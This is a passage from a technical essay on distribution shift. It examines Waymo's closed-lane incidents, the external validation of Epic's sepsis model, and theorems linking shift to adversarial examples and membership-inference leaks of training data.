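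A second problem is the small number of incidents, since, as Varshney pointed out, an average is a poor guide to a handful of cases. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn. If each incident had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in all 11. The clean record therefore can't rule out a very high risk per incident, though it isn't evidence that the risk is high. The incidents were also not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent ones would.

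Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so much lower than those of human drivers if its software failed in many of the challenging situations that drivers meet. That is a fair inference for common situations, such as another driver running a red light, because failures there would noticeably raise the overall crash rate, but not for situations that a car meets once in several million miles.

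The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently examined Waymo's crashes. Counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, it found 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, which its president described as a result "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

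Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that frequent changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo pools the miles from different releases because each release has too few on its own, so the average covers a series of systems, most of which are no longer on the road.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

Field records cannot show how a car would have behaved with different training data. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) created shifts deliberately. They studied trajectory prediction, the part of automated driving that forecasts where road users will go next, using about 45,000 recorded scenes from a data set that Waymo publishes for research. For each shift, they held back 15% of the scenes, chosen to be unlike the rest, and trained five models on scenes from the remainder.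 As a control, they chose the 15% at random.

Four of the models use a map and the movements of other road users. The fifth, which is much simpler, uses only the past path of the vehicle whose future it predicts. Each model predicts several possible paths, and the main error measure is the distance between the vehicle's true final position and the closest predicted one. The table shows how much this error changed between familiar scenes and the held-back ones. The last column covers predicted collisions, meaning the share of scenes in which a predicted path passes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

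| Held-back scenes | Change in position error, four full models | Change in position error, simple model | Change in predicted collisions, average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | −1% to +1% | +1% | 0% |
| Most bystanders, whom the team then deleted from the scene | +21% to +27% | +12% | −22% |
| Most dangerous for the vehicle | +8% to +21% | +3% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts, mostly long straight roads | +8% to +37% | −5% | −5% |

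Some of the held-back scenes are probably harder in themselves, so Navarro and colleagues go too far in attributing all these differences to the shift. The simple model ignores bystanders, so deleting them should not affect it, yet its error rose by 12% on those scenes. A good part of the full models' loss of accuracy there probably came from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The road layouts give clearer evidence of an effect from the shift. The simple model did slightly better on the straight roads, which suggests that they were easier, while all four full models did worse. The full models had been trained on complicated junctions, and some of what they learned did not carry over.

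The collision column shows that a larger loss of accuracy doesn't always mean more predicted collisions, so the choice of measure matters. On the most dangerous scenes, errors in position grew less than under the other two shifts, but predicted collisions rose by a quarter. AutoBot had the largest relative loss of accuracy under that shift, yet it had predicted collisions in only 3.2% of scenes, against 6.6% to 7.8% for the other full models.

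These research models were much smaller than a commercial system, and the team trained each of them once per shift, so the results include some random variation. Unfamiliar scenes typically increased this one component's error by 10% to 20%. That is a gradual loss, whereas driving into a closed lane is a single wrong decision, and the benchmark does not include closures. The results make it credible that shift contributed to Waymo's failures, but they do not show that it caused them.

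### A sepsis alarm outside its training hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay. The company developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a thorough test.

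Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

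The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents.

Epic replied that the study left out the tuning hospitals have to do before they use the model. This is partly right about the missed cases, since a lower threshold would have caught more of them, though it would also have caused more false alarms. But the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain a drop from at least 0.76 to 0.63.

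Distribution shift could explain the lower score, since Michigan's patients were not those of the three original health systems and several years had passed. The label is another possible explanation, because Epic's developers took their sepsis cases largely from billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria such as signs of organ failure. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said at the time that the model was essentially trying to predict what physicians were already doing. A changed definition counts as concept drift in Varshney's scheme, but this change would have lowered the score even on Epic's original patients.

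Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated this problem further at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill thus came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A model with that flaw would be of little use as an early warning even in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

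Evidence of distribution shift is stronger when one team applies the same test in several places. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of Epic's model varied between the hospitals and tended to be lower where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Because the hospitals belonged to one network and the researchers used one method, differences in the patients are a more likely explanation than differences in the label. In 2022 Epic revised the model and, according to STAT News, began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, which suggests the company also thought that a model from elsewhere might not fit.

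### What incident records leave out

Public records of failure are not a random sample. American rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In November 2026, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles had been in 536 of the state's 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that year. Without mileage, Waymo's share could be high because its cars are dangerous or because it has most of the cars.

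The crash reports also need a lot of cleaning. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the Insurance Institute's researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. The researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads.

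Failures that don't cause a crash are even harder to count. The closed-lane incidents became known through passengers, videos, the California regulator and Waymo's own filings. Hospitals have even less evidence, since a sepsis case that the alarm missed looks like any other case that doctors found late. A hospital that never compares its alarm's scores with later diagnoses has no failures to report, so the published validations come from hospitals with the staff and curiosity to check.

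These records also do not show how the systems would perform against attackers. Nobody altered the cones on Route 101 to deceive a car, and nobody at Michigan tried to work out whose records Epic had used for training. Waymo's low crash rate on city streets was measured among drivers and pedestrians who were not looking for weaknesses in its software.

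## What can be proved about shift and adversarial inputs

An attack on a model's inputs changes their distribution, so theorems can help settle whether a model that fails under shift is also easier to attack. But each theorem depends on assumptions, some of which are hard to check in a real system.

### A limit on the error after a shift

The standard result about classifiers on new data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers with two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and measures loss by the error rate. For every classifier h in a given family,

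error of h on new data ≤ error of h on old data + ½d + λ

Developers can estimate the first term from labelled data that they held back at the old hospital.

The second term, ½d, measures how different the two hospitals' inputs are. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of each hospital's X-rays, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the old hospital's X-rays and 20% of the new one's, for example, ½d is at least 0.15. Counting disagreements requires no diagnoses, so developers can estimate d from images alone, with an error that shrinks as they collect more.

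The last term, λ, depends on the correct answers. It is the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single classifier in the family achieves, so it is small only if one classifier could do well at both.

Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total. At the new hospital, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than at the old hospital. At the old hospital, the two disagree only on images where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

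Nobody can check λ or the covariate shift assumption from unlabelled data, because the images don't show whether the two hospitals' radiologists would label them the same way. Suppose both hospitals have the same mix of X-rays, so d is zero, but their radiologists disagree about a faint shadow that appears on 20% of them. A classifier that was perfect at the old hospital is wrong about 20% of images at the new one. Every classifier is wrong about the shadow at one hospital or the other, so λ is 0.2 and the bound is exact. If the radiologists agreed, the images would be the same but λ would be zero.

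*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) accordingly notes that estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new distribution. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute, even for simple families of classifiers. It replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules in the two distributions, which is easier to interpret but still depends on labels from the new distribution.

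The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the family contains the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise an X-ray's source hospital, and another that always gives the same answer. The two disagree on almost all of one hospital's images and almost none of the other's. Then ½d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, although the pneumonia classifier in that study lost only a moderate amount of accuracy. A large bound therefore doesn't predict failure, although a small one does guarantee good performance. A more flexible family can lower λ but also raise d, so it doesn't necessarily tighten the bound.

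A few labels from the new hospital help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α times the error on the new labelled data plus (1 − α) times the error on the old. The effects of d and λ are then multiplied by 1 − α, so raising α reduces them but makes training rely more on the small new sample. The best α depends on the sizes of the two samples and the distance between them. A related bound limits how much a membership inference attacker can gain when the data change.

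The bound is of little use for adversarial examples because d depends on how classifiers respond to the inputs. A change too small for a person to see can make two classifiers disagree on nearly every image, which makes d large. A theory of attacks needs a distance based on how far the inputs moved.

### Planning for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the model whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor deciding how much to stock while knowing only the average and variance of demand. For a set 𝒬 of distributions, the model f should minimise

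max over Q in 𝒬 of [average of ℓ(f(x), y) under Q]

If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as empirical risk minimisation. If it contains the two kinds of patients from the earlier hospital example, DRO selects the compromise model, whose highest cost is 30, compared with 40 and 60 for the other two. Varshney's safety reserve also selects the compromise, but it compares each model's cost with the lowest achievable one, while DRO uses the cost itself.

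Kuhn and colleagues relate DRO to a preference seen in experiments. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown urn might have better odds. The two urns illustrate the distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty in the engineering definition of safety, and DRO is one way to act on that distinction.

The result depends heavily on the set. Some sets contain only reweighted versions of the training data, which might have more elderly patients but no new kinds of image. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you have to move examples to turn one distribution into another. Distributions in these sets can include inputs that never appeared in training. The strictest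 version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the length of the longest move under the plan that makes that move as short as possible.

With that version, an adversary who can move each input by at most r is a special case of DRO:

average under P of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] = max over Q within distance r of P of [average of ℓ(f(x), y) under Q]

On the left, the adversary adds the worst allowed change δ to each input and leaves its label alone. On the right, the whole distribution changes. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) includes a two-step proof that the two sides are equal. Moving every input to its worst neighbour produces a distribution within distance r, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Any distribution within distance r results from moving each input by at most r, so the loss on each moved input can't exceed the loss at the worst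 neighbour. Adversarial training is therefore DRO over this set, but only approximately, because developers usually can't find the exact worst neighbour.

The equivalence also connects attacks during use to one kind of data poisoning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) considers an attacker who alters each training input by at most r. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original distribution lies within r of the poisoned one. A model that does well on every distribution within r of the poisoned data therefore also does well on the original data. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who changes labels or makes larger alterations.

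Other Wasserstein distances allow the adversary to spread its changes unevenly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) worked this out for linear regression in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. Suppose there are four training examples and r = 1. Under the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the adversary can move each example by up to 1. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, the squares of the four moves can total up to 4, so the adversary can move one example by 2 and leave the rest unchanged. With a suitable measure of length, the 2-Wasserstein version of the regression problem is the same as square-root Lasso, an established regression method that penalises large weights.

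The equivalence makes adversarial inputs a kind of distribution shift, but it doesn't imply that a model that fails at a new hospital is easier to attack. The new hospital's X-rays show different people and come from different machines, so they differ from the old ones by far more than the small pixel changes that adversarial training normally covers. A set of distributions large enough to include them would also include some in which the images are unrecognisable, and no model does well on those.

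Sinha and colleagues state that their guarantees cover small to moderate changes. Their method replaces the fixed limit with a penalty, weighted by γ, for moving an input. During training, the algorithm searches for the change to each example that raises the loss most after subtracting the penalty. If the loss varies smoothly with the input and γ is large enough, this search has a single peak and is easy to solve. The method then gives a certificate, an upper limit on the loss under any distribution within the chosen distance. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. For networks built from ReLUs, common units whose output has a sharp corner, finding the worst input is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

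### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derive a more direct link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They study random noise, a simple kind of covariate shift because an image with moderate noise should keep its label. They ask how close the nearest misclassified image must be to the original if a classifier sometimes fails on noisy versions of it.

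Start with an image that the classifier gets right, and suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong, with μ below one half. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with standard deviation 0.1 puts the nearest error about 0.23 away.

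The formula doesn't depend on the size of the image, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can push the image across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation 0.1, and it exceeds 0.23 about 1% of the time. The total length of the noise does grow with the number of values in the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so typical noise has length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, which is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. An attacker can reach that error with a much smaller change than typical noise by putting all of it into the one direction that matters, instead of spreading it over all 3,072. With only three values, typical noise would have length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error.

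This helps to explain the observation in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) that random noise usually has to be very strong to fool a neural network, although tiny adversarial changes fool it on almost any input. The decision boundary is far away in most random directions but very close in a few.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but part of the result follows without that assumption from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for every classifier, and a flat boundary is the best case. With the same noise and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Raising that limit to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate in noise to about 1 in 3.5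 million.

The theorem does not limit how far the clean image is from the nearest error. For example, a classifier could be right about every version of an image within distance 5.7 of the clean one and wrong about everything farther away. Typical noise has length 5.5 and rarely varies much, so the classifier gets about 1% of the noisy versions wrong. A typical noisy version is about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.7 from the nearest error, so no small change to it can fool the classifier.

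Whether clean images are close to errors in practice therefore has to be tested. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula was roughly right for most clean test images they tried, except on one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. They could only search for the nearest error, so the true distance may be shorter than they reported. In one example, the network mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy versions. The formula put the nearest such error 0.25 away, and the search found one at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at a distance of 0.024.

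The isoperimetric result comes closest in this theory to showing that failure under shift makes a model easier to attack, but it covers only one shift, Gaussian noise, and only inputs that are already noisy. Gaussian noise changes an image equally in every direction, whereas a move to a new hospital changes particular things, such as the patients' ages or the markings on the film. The model's errors at the new hospital could all lie far from any X-ray that the old hospital would produce.

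### How adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves that training against attacks can make a model less robust to natural shift, so the two kinds of robustness do not always go together. The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The correct answer depends only on the stable features and random noise, while the spurious features are correlated with the stable ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight.

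For an adversary with limit r, they show that the average loss is

0.36σ² + (0.80σ + r‖w‖)²

Here σ² is the average squared error without an attack, ‖w‖ is the size of the weights, and the two constants are rounded. With r = 0 the expression equals σ², the ordinary loss. With a positive r, large weights increase the loss because the adversary can use them to move the prediction further. Training then produces a slightly less accurate model with smaller weights, and one way to make the weights smaller is to spread the prediction across more features.

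The right measure of size depends on what limits the adversary. The table gives an invented example in which a stable and a spurious feature are almost perfectly correlated in the training data, so a model could use either. It shows how far an adversary with a limit of 1 can move the prediction.

| Weights on the stable and spurious features | Limit on the total change (ℓ₁) | Limit on the length of the change (ℓ₂) | Limit on the change to any one feature (ℓ∞) |
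|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.17, when the spurious feature has three times the scale | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Under the first two limits, a model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to attack, because the adversary has to divide its allowed change between the features. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount at once, so using both features doesn't help if they have the same scale. It does help if the spurious feature has a larger scale, because a change of the same size then distorts it proportionally less.

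Moayeri and colleagues solved the model numerically with two stable and three spurious features. Under the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits, the share of weight on spurious features grew with the adversary's budget. Under the ℓ₁ limit, it levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious, because a very strong adversary makes equal weights the best choice. When they then broke the correlation between stable and spurious features, models that used every feature lost more accuracy than models restricted to the stable ones.

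This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' result, because the two results concern different shifts. Random noise on a photograph of a cow in a field obscures the cow and the grass alike, but the grass is still evidence of a cow. Moayeri and colleagues consider the case where the cow is on a beach. A model that starts using the background as well as the animal could become more reliable on noisy photographs and less reliable on photographs of cows on beaches.

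The theorem treats stable and spurious features as separate parts of the input, although a single pixel in a real image can carry both. It also assumes unlimited data, in which case ordinary training doesn't rely on spurious features. Real networks often do rely on them without any adversarial training, as the classifiers trained on pneumonia scans and coloured digits did, and the theorem doesn't cover adversarial training that starts from such a model.

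### When adversarial training helps instead

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse that case. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, each half of the time, and a linear classifier has to predict it from two features. In the simplest version, each feature is a single number with standard deviation 1:

- The stable feature has an average of μ₁ when the label is +1 and −μ₁ when it is −1.
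- The spurious feature follows the same pattern with μ₂, but for a share 1 − ζ of examples its sign is reversed.

The correlation strength ζ (zeta) is 0.5 when the spurious feature is useless and close to 1 when it is nearly always right. Separability, m₁ = μ₁² or m₂ = μ₂², measures how easy a feature is to read. A stable feature alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time if its separability is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 4.

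Let τ be the weight on the spurious feature relative to the stable one, after allowing for any difference between μ₁ and μ₂. For ordinary training it satisfies

τ = tanh(½ ln(ζ / (1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂ / (m₁ + τ²m₂))

where tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. A stronger correlation raises the first term and with it the weight on the spurious feature. With both separabilities at 1 and ζ at 0.95, τ is about 0.76. The classifier is right on 90% of the training distribution but only 75% of balanced data, in which the spurious feature is useless. Using the stable feature alone would give 84% on both. When ζ is 0.6, τ falls to about 0.10 and accuracy on balanced data is almost 84%.

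Suppose an adversary alters the training data to make this classifier fail, and a second classifier learns from the altered data. With ζ at 0.6, the spurious feature points toward the correct label by 0.2 on average and the stable feature by 1. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.1 reduces these averages to 0.1 and 0.9. Because the spurious feature's average falls by half and the stable feature's by only a tenth, the second classifier gives the spurious feature less relative weight, about 0.06. An adversary with an ℓ₂ limit of comparable size instead concentrates on the stable feature, which the first classifier uses most, and the relative weight on the spurious feature rises slightly, to about 0.11.

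The same reasoning roughly explains the results when the correlation is strong. If the spurious feature is easier to read than the stable one, a fixed change to each feature damages the stable one proportionally more, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature. The effect reverses if the stable feature is easier to read.

Wang and colleagues calculated the change in accuracy on balanced data across a range of separabilities and correlation strengths, for an adversary who can change each feature by at most 0.01. Both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks during training could reduce accuracy when the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to read. ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and could still improve it when the correlation was severe, provided that the stable feature was easier to read. This is consistent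 with the condition that Moayeri and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks, since a feature with a larger scale is also easier to read if its random variation stays the same.

Wang and colleagues replaced adversarial training with a two-stage proxy to make the mathematics tractable. They trained one classifier on clean data, altered the data once to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. Full adversarial training attacks the current model again at every step, so the adversary can respond when the model starts to rely on a different feature. It gave a similar pattern in simulations with two features, but they have no proof for that case.

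They also tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data. A deep network learns its own features, and researchers have no good way to measure how separable a background or a hospital's markings are in real images. A developer who knows that a data set contains a spurious correlation therefore can't yet calculate whether adversarial training would make the model more or less dependent on it.

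## What can be proved about shift and leaks of training data

Membership inference exploits the difference between a model's behaviour on its training records and on other data. Distribution shift usually widens this difference, so one might expect a model that fails under shift to leak more as well. A theorem close to this is easy to prove, but only if the definition of membership inference also credits the attacker with information the model did not reveal.

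### From a loss gap to an attack

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game. The developers draw n training records from a distribution and train a model on them. The attacker then receives, with equal probability, either one of those records or a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker knows n and the distribution, can query the model, and must guess which kind of record it received.

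Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. A simple attacker checks the model's loss on the record, says "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise says "member". This gives

true positive rate = 1 − (average loss on training records)/B

false positive rate = 1 − (average loss on new records)/B

Subtracting the second from the first gives the membership advantage:

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records)/B = generalisation gap/B

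For example, suppose B is 1 and a pneumonia classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on its training records and 0.10 on new patients at the same hospital. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 0.05, which gives an accuracy of 52.5%. If the non-members instead come from a second hospital, where the loss is 0.45, the advantage rises to 0.40 and the accuracy to 70%. This is the simplest argument that shift makes leaks worse, but it departs from the original game, in which non-members come from the training distribution.

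Attackers who know more can do better. Suppose a model predicts a number and its errors follow a normal distribution. An attacker who knows the typical size of the errors on training records and on new records can work out which kind a given record is more likely to be. When errors are typically twice as large on new records, this attacker's advantage is 0.32. An attacker who knows only the typical training error, which developers often publish with the model, can say "member" whenever the error is smaller than that and still have an advantage of 0.30.

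*The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows with a counterexample that a larger generalization gap doesn't always mean a larger leak. In a version with invented numbers, two models both give the correct label a probability of 90% on every training record. On new records, model A gives it 90% half the time and 14% the other half, while model B always gives it 61%. Model B is right about every new record and A about only half of them, and B also has the lower average loss. But an attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the correct label's probability is 90% has an advantage of 0.5 against A and 1 against B, because B's confidence differs between training records and all new ones. The gap divided by the maximum loss is therefore only a lower bound on the best attacker's advantage.

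### Leaks without overfitting

Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues prove this by considering sabotaged training software. For each training record, the software uses a secret key to compute a meaningless input and label, and makes the model give that label for that input. An attacker with the key can repeat the computation for any record and check whether the model's answer matches. If the software does this with 10 keys and there are two possible labels, a non-member passes all 10 checks with probability 1/1,024, so the attacker's advantage is about 0.999. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, and its generalisation gap hardly changes.

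A model can also leak information about its training data without being sabotaged. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked models with little or no overfitting by first looking for unusual records. They trained reference models without a given record, recorded how those models classified it, and then tested whether the target model's answer was unusual by comparison. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits they found 16 vulnerable ones. In 74% of the models, 93% of the attack's "member" guesses about these images were correct. Regularisation, a standard way to reduce overfitting, did not fully prevent the leaks. The attack was much less effective on records of cancer patients, succeeding in only about 3% of the models.

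Long and colleagues attribute these leaks to a record's unique influence, meaning an effect on the model's answers that no other record would have had. An unusual digit in the training data may help the model classify similar digits, so it can have this influence without creating a gap between training and test accuracy. In some cases the attacker learned more by querying the model on related records than on the record itself.

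This kind of leak doesn't show up in average scores. If an attacker identified those 16 images perfectly and guessed at random on the other 19,984, the average advantage would be 0.0008. A developer who looked only at the average, or at the generalisation gap, would conclude that the model was safe. Good performance on new data, whether from the same distribution or another, therefore can't prove that a model protects everyone in its training data.

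### The argument for causal models

Tople and colleagues start from the loss argument and ask which models would have a small gap even after a shift. They compare causal models, which use only the features that directly cause the label, with associational models, which may use any feature that predicts it. To predict heart disease, a causal model might use smoking and blood pressure, while an associational model might also use the patient's postcode and the tests a doctor has ordered. The sepsis alarm that picked up signs of doctors' suspicions was associational.

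Their first theorem limits how much a model's loss can rise between its training records and a new population. For any model, the limit is the sum of

- the ordinary generalisation gap,
- a distance between the old and new populations, similar to the one in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, and
- the loss, on each of the two populations, of the model that was best on the old one.

If the causes fully determine the label, the third part is zero for causal models, because the same rule is best everywhere. It need not be zero for associational models, since a rule that relies on postcodes can fail in another city. The upper bounds on the first two parts are no larger for causal models, because causal models are a subset of associational models, and a smaller family has less room to overfit or to differ in its predictions. If the label is partly random, the theorem guarantees this ordering between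 causal and associational models only for the worst new population.

The theorem compares upper limits on loss, not actual losses, so an associational model with a higher limit may still do better than a causal one after a mild shift, for example if the postcodes remain informative.

The second step concerns differential privacy. The sensitivity of a training procedure is the largest change in the model's parameters that replacing one record can cause. If developers add the privacy noise to the parameters, then

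ε = sensitivity / scale of the noise

Tople and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of causal training is no higher than that of associational training, so the same noise gives it an equal or smaller ε. In an invented example with a noise scale of 0.04, a sensitivity of 0.02 gives ε = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.05 gives ε = 1.25. They reach a similar conclusion for a method in which several models train on separate parts of the data and vote on each answer, with noise added to the vote. If causal models agree more often, one record is less likely to change the result.

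Finally, they conclude that the worst-case advantage of a membership inference attacker is no higher against a causal model than against an associational one. They reach this conclusion both for the simple loss-based attacker and, when developers add equal noise, for any attacker. They also conclude that with unlimited training data the advantage falls to zero against a causal model, but generally not against an associational one.

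### What the theorems require

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The developers observe every direct cause of the label. Mahajan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the theorems, call this "unrealistic for most applications".
- The relation between the causes and the label is the same in both populations.
- The new population contains no combination of features that was impossible in the old one.
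- For the sensitivity result, the loss is strongly convex, meaning that as a function of the model's parameters it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and a minimum amount of curvature. The loss of a deep neural network doesn't have this shape.

The first assumption also limits which problems the theory covers. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so a classifier that predicts pneumonia from the shadow isn't a causal model by this definition. Tople and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a disease may require using its symptoms, and that such a model could fail if something else changes them. A new X-ray machine, for example, could change how the shadow looks.

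The proof of the sensitivity result also has a gap. Let λ be the minimum curvature of the loss and ρ the fastest rate at which it can change with the parameters. The last step works only if the causal model's sensitivity is at least 8ρ/(λn), but the inequalities in the same proof imply that it is at most 4ρ/(λn), so the condition never holds, however large n is. The result could still be true in many cases, since a model with fewer features has fewer parameters for one record to disturb, but the proof doesn't establish it. The smaller ε and the result for any attacker both rely on the sensitivity result, while the voting argument and the result for the loss-based attacker don't.

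### Recognising a population instead of a record

A more basic problem is how the attack is defined. In Yeom and colleagues' game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the record alone offers no clue and any advantage must come from the model. They allow a "new" record to coincide with a training record, because excluding such coincidences would give the attacker a small hint unrelated to the model. Tople and colleagues let the non-members come from a different population, provided that the causes have the same relation to the label there. They also give the attacker the record, which may itself offer a clue.

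The attacker can then succeed without using the model. Suppose 70% of the patients at the old hospital are over 60, compared with 30% at the new one. An attacker who says "member" about everyone over 60 has a true positive rate of 0.7, a false positive rate of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.40. But this attacker can't tell which of the old hospital's patients were in the training data, and would say "member" about a patient over 60 whose record the developers never saw.

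Attackers who look only at the loss face a less obvious version of the same problem. Imagine a classifier that a doctor wrote from a textbook, using no patient records. If its loss is 0.05 at the old hospital and 0.45 at the new one, the formula still gives an advantage of 0.40, although the classifier cannot contain any information about individual patients. The loss attack on the trained classifier in the first example also had an advantage of 0.40, but that number has two parts:

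0.45 − 0.05 = (0.10 − 0.05) + (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.05 + 0.35

The first part, 0.05, comes from the difference between the classifier's training patients and other patients at the same hospital, and is evidence of membership. The other 0.35 comes from the difference between the two hospitals. An audit that takes its non-members from the second hospital measures the sum, so it would report a large privacy leak for a classifier that had merely failed to generalise.

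The claim about unlimited data no longer holds under the changed definition. Its proof assumes that the attacker's guess depends only on the model, but the definition also gives the attacker the record. The attacker who guesses from age keeps the advantage of 0.40 against every model, causal or not, however much data the developers collect.

The claim can still fail when the attacker sees only a record's loss and not the record itself. Suppose the label is partly random, so that even the best causal model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If 10% of the old hospital's patients are older and 90% of the new one's are, the model's error rate is 13% at the old hospital and 37% at the new one. The loss attack then has an advantage of 0.24, even with unlimited data. The claim holds for this attack when the causes completely determine the label, because the best causal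 model then makes no errors at either hospital.

If the non-members come from the training distribution instead, the advantage falls to zero for causal models and usually for associational models too, because with unlimited data a well-behaved training procedure converges to a single function that no individual record affects. The two kinds of model therefore differ only under shift, and the difference is mostly in how well a model's errors distinguish one population from another.

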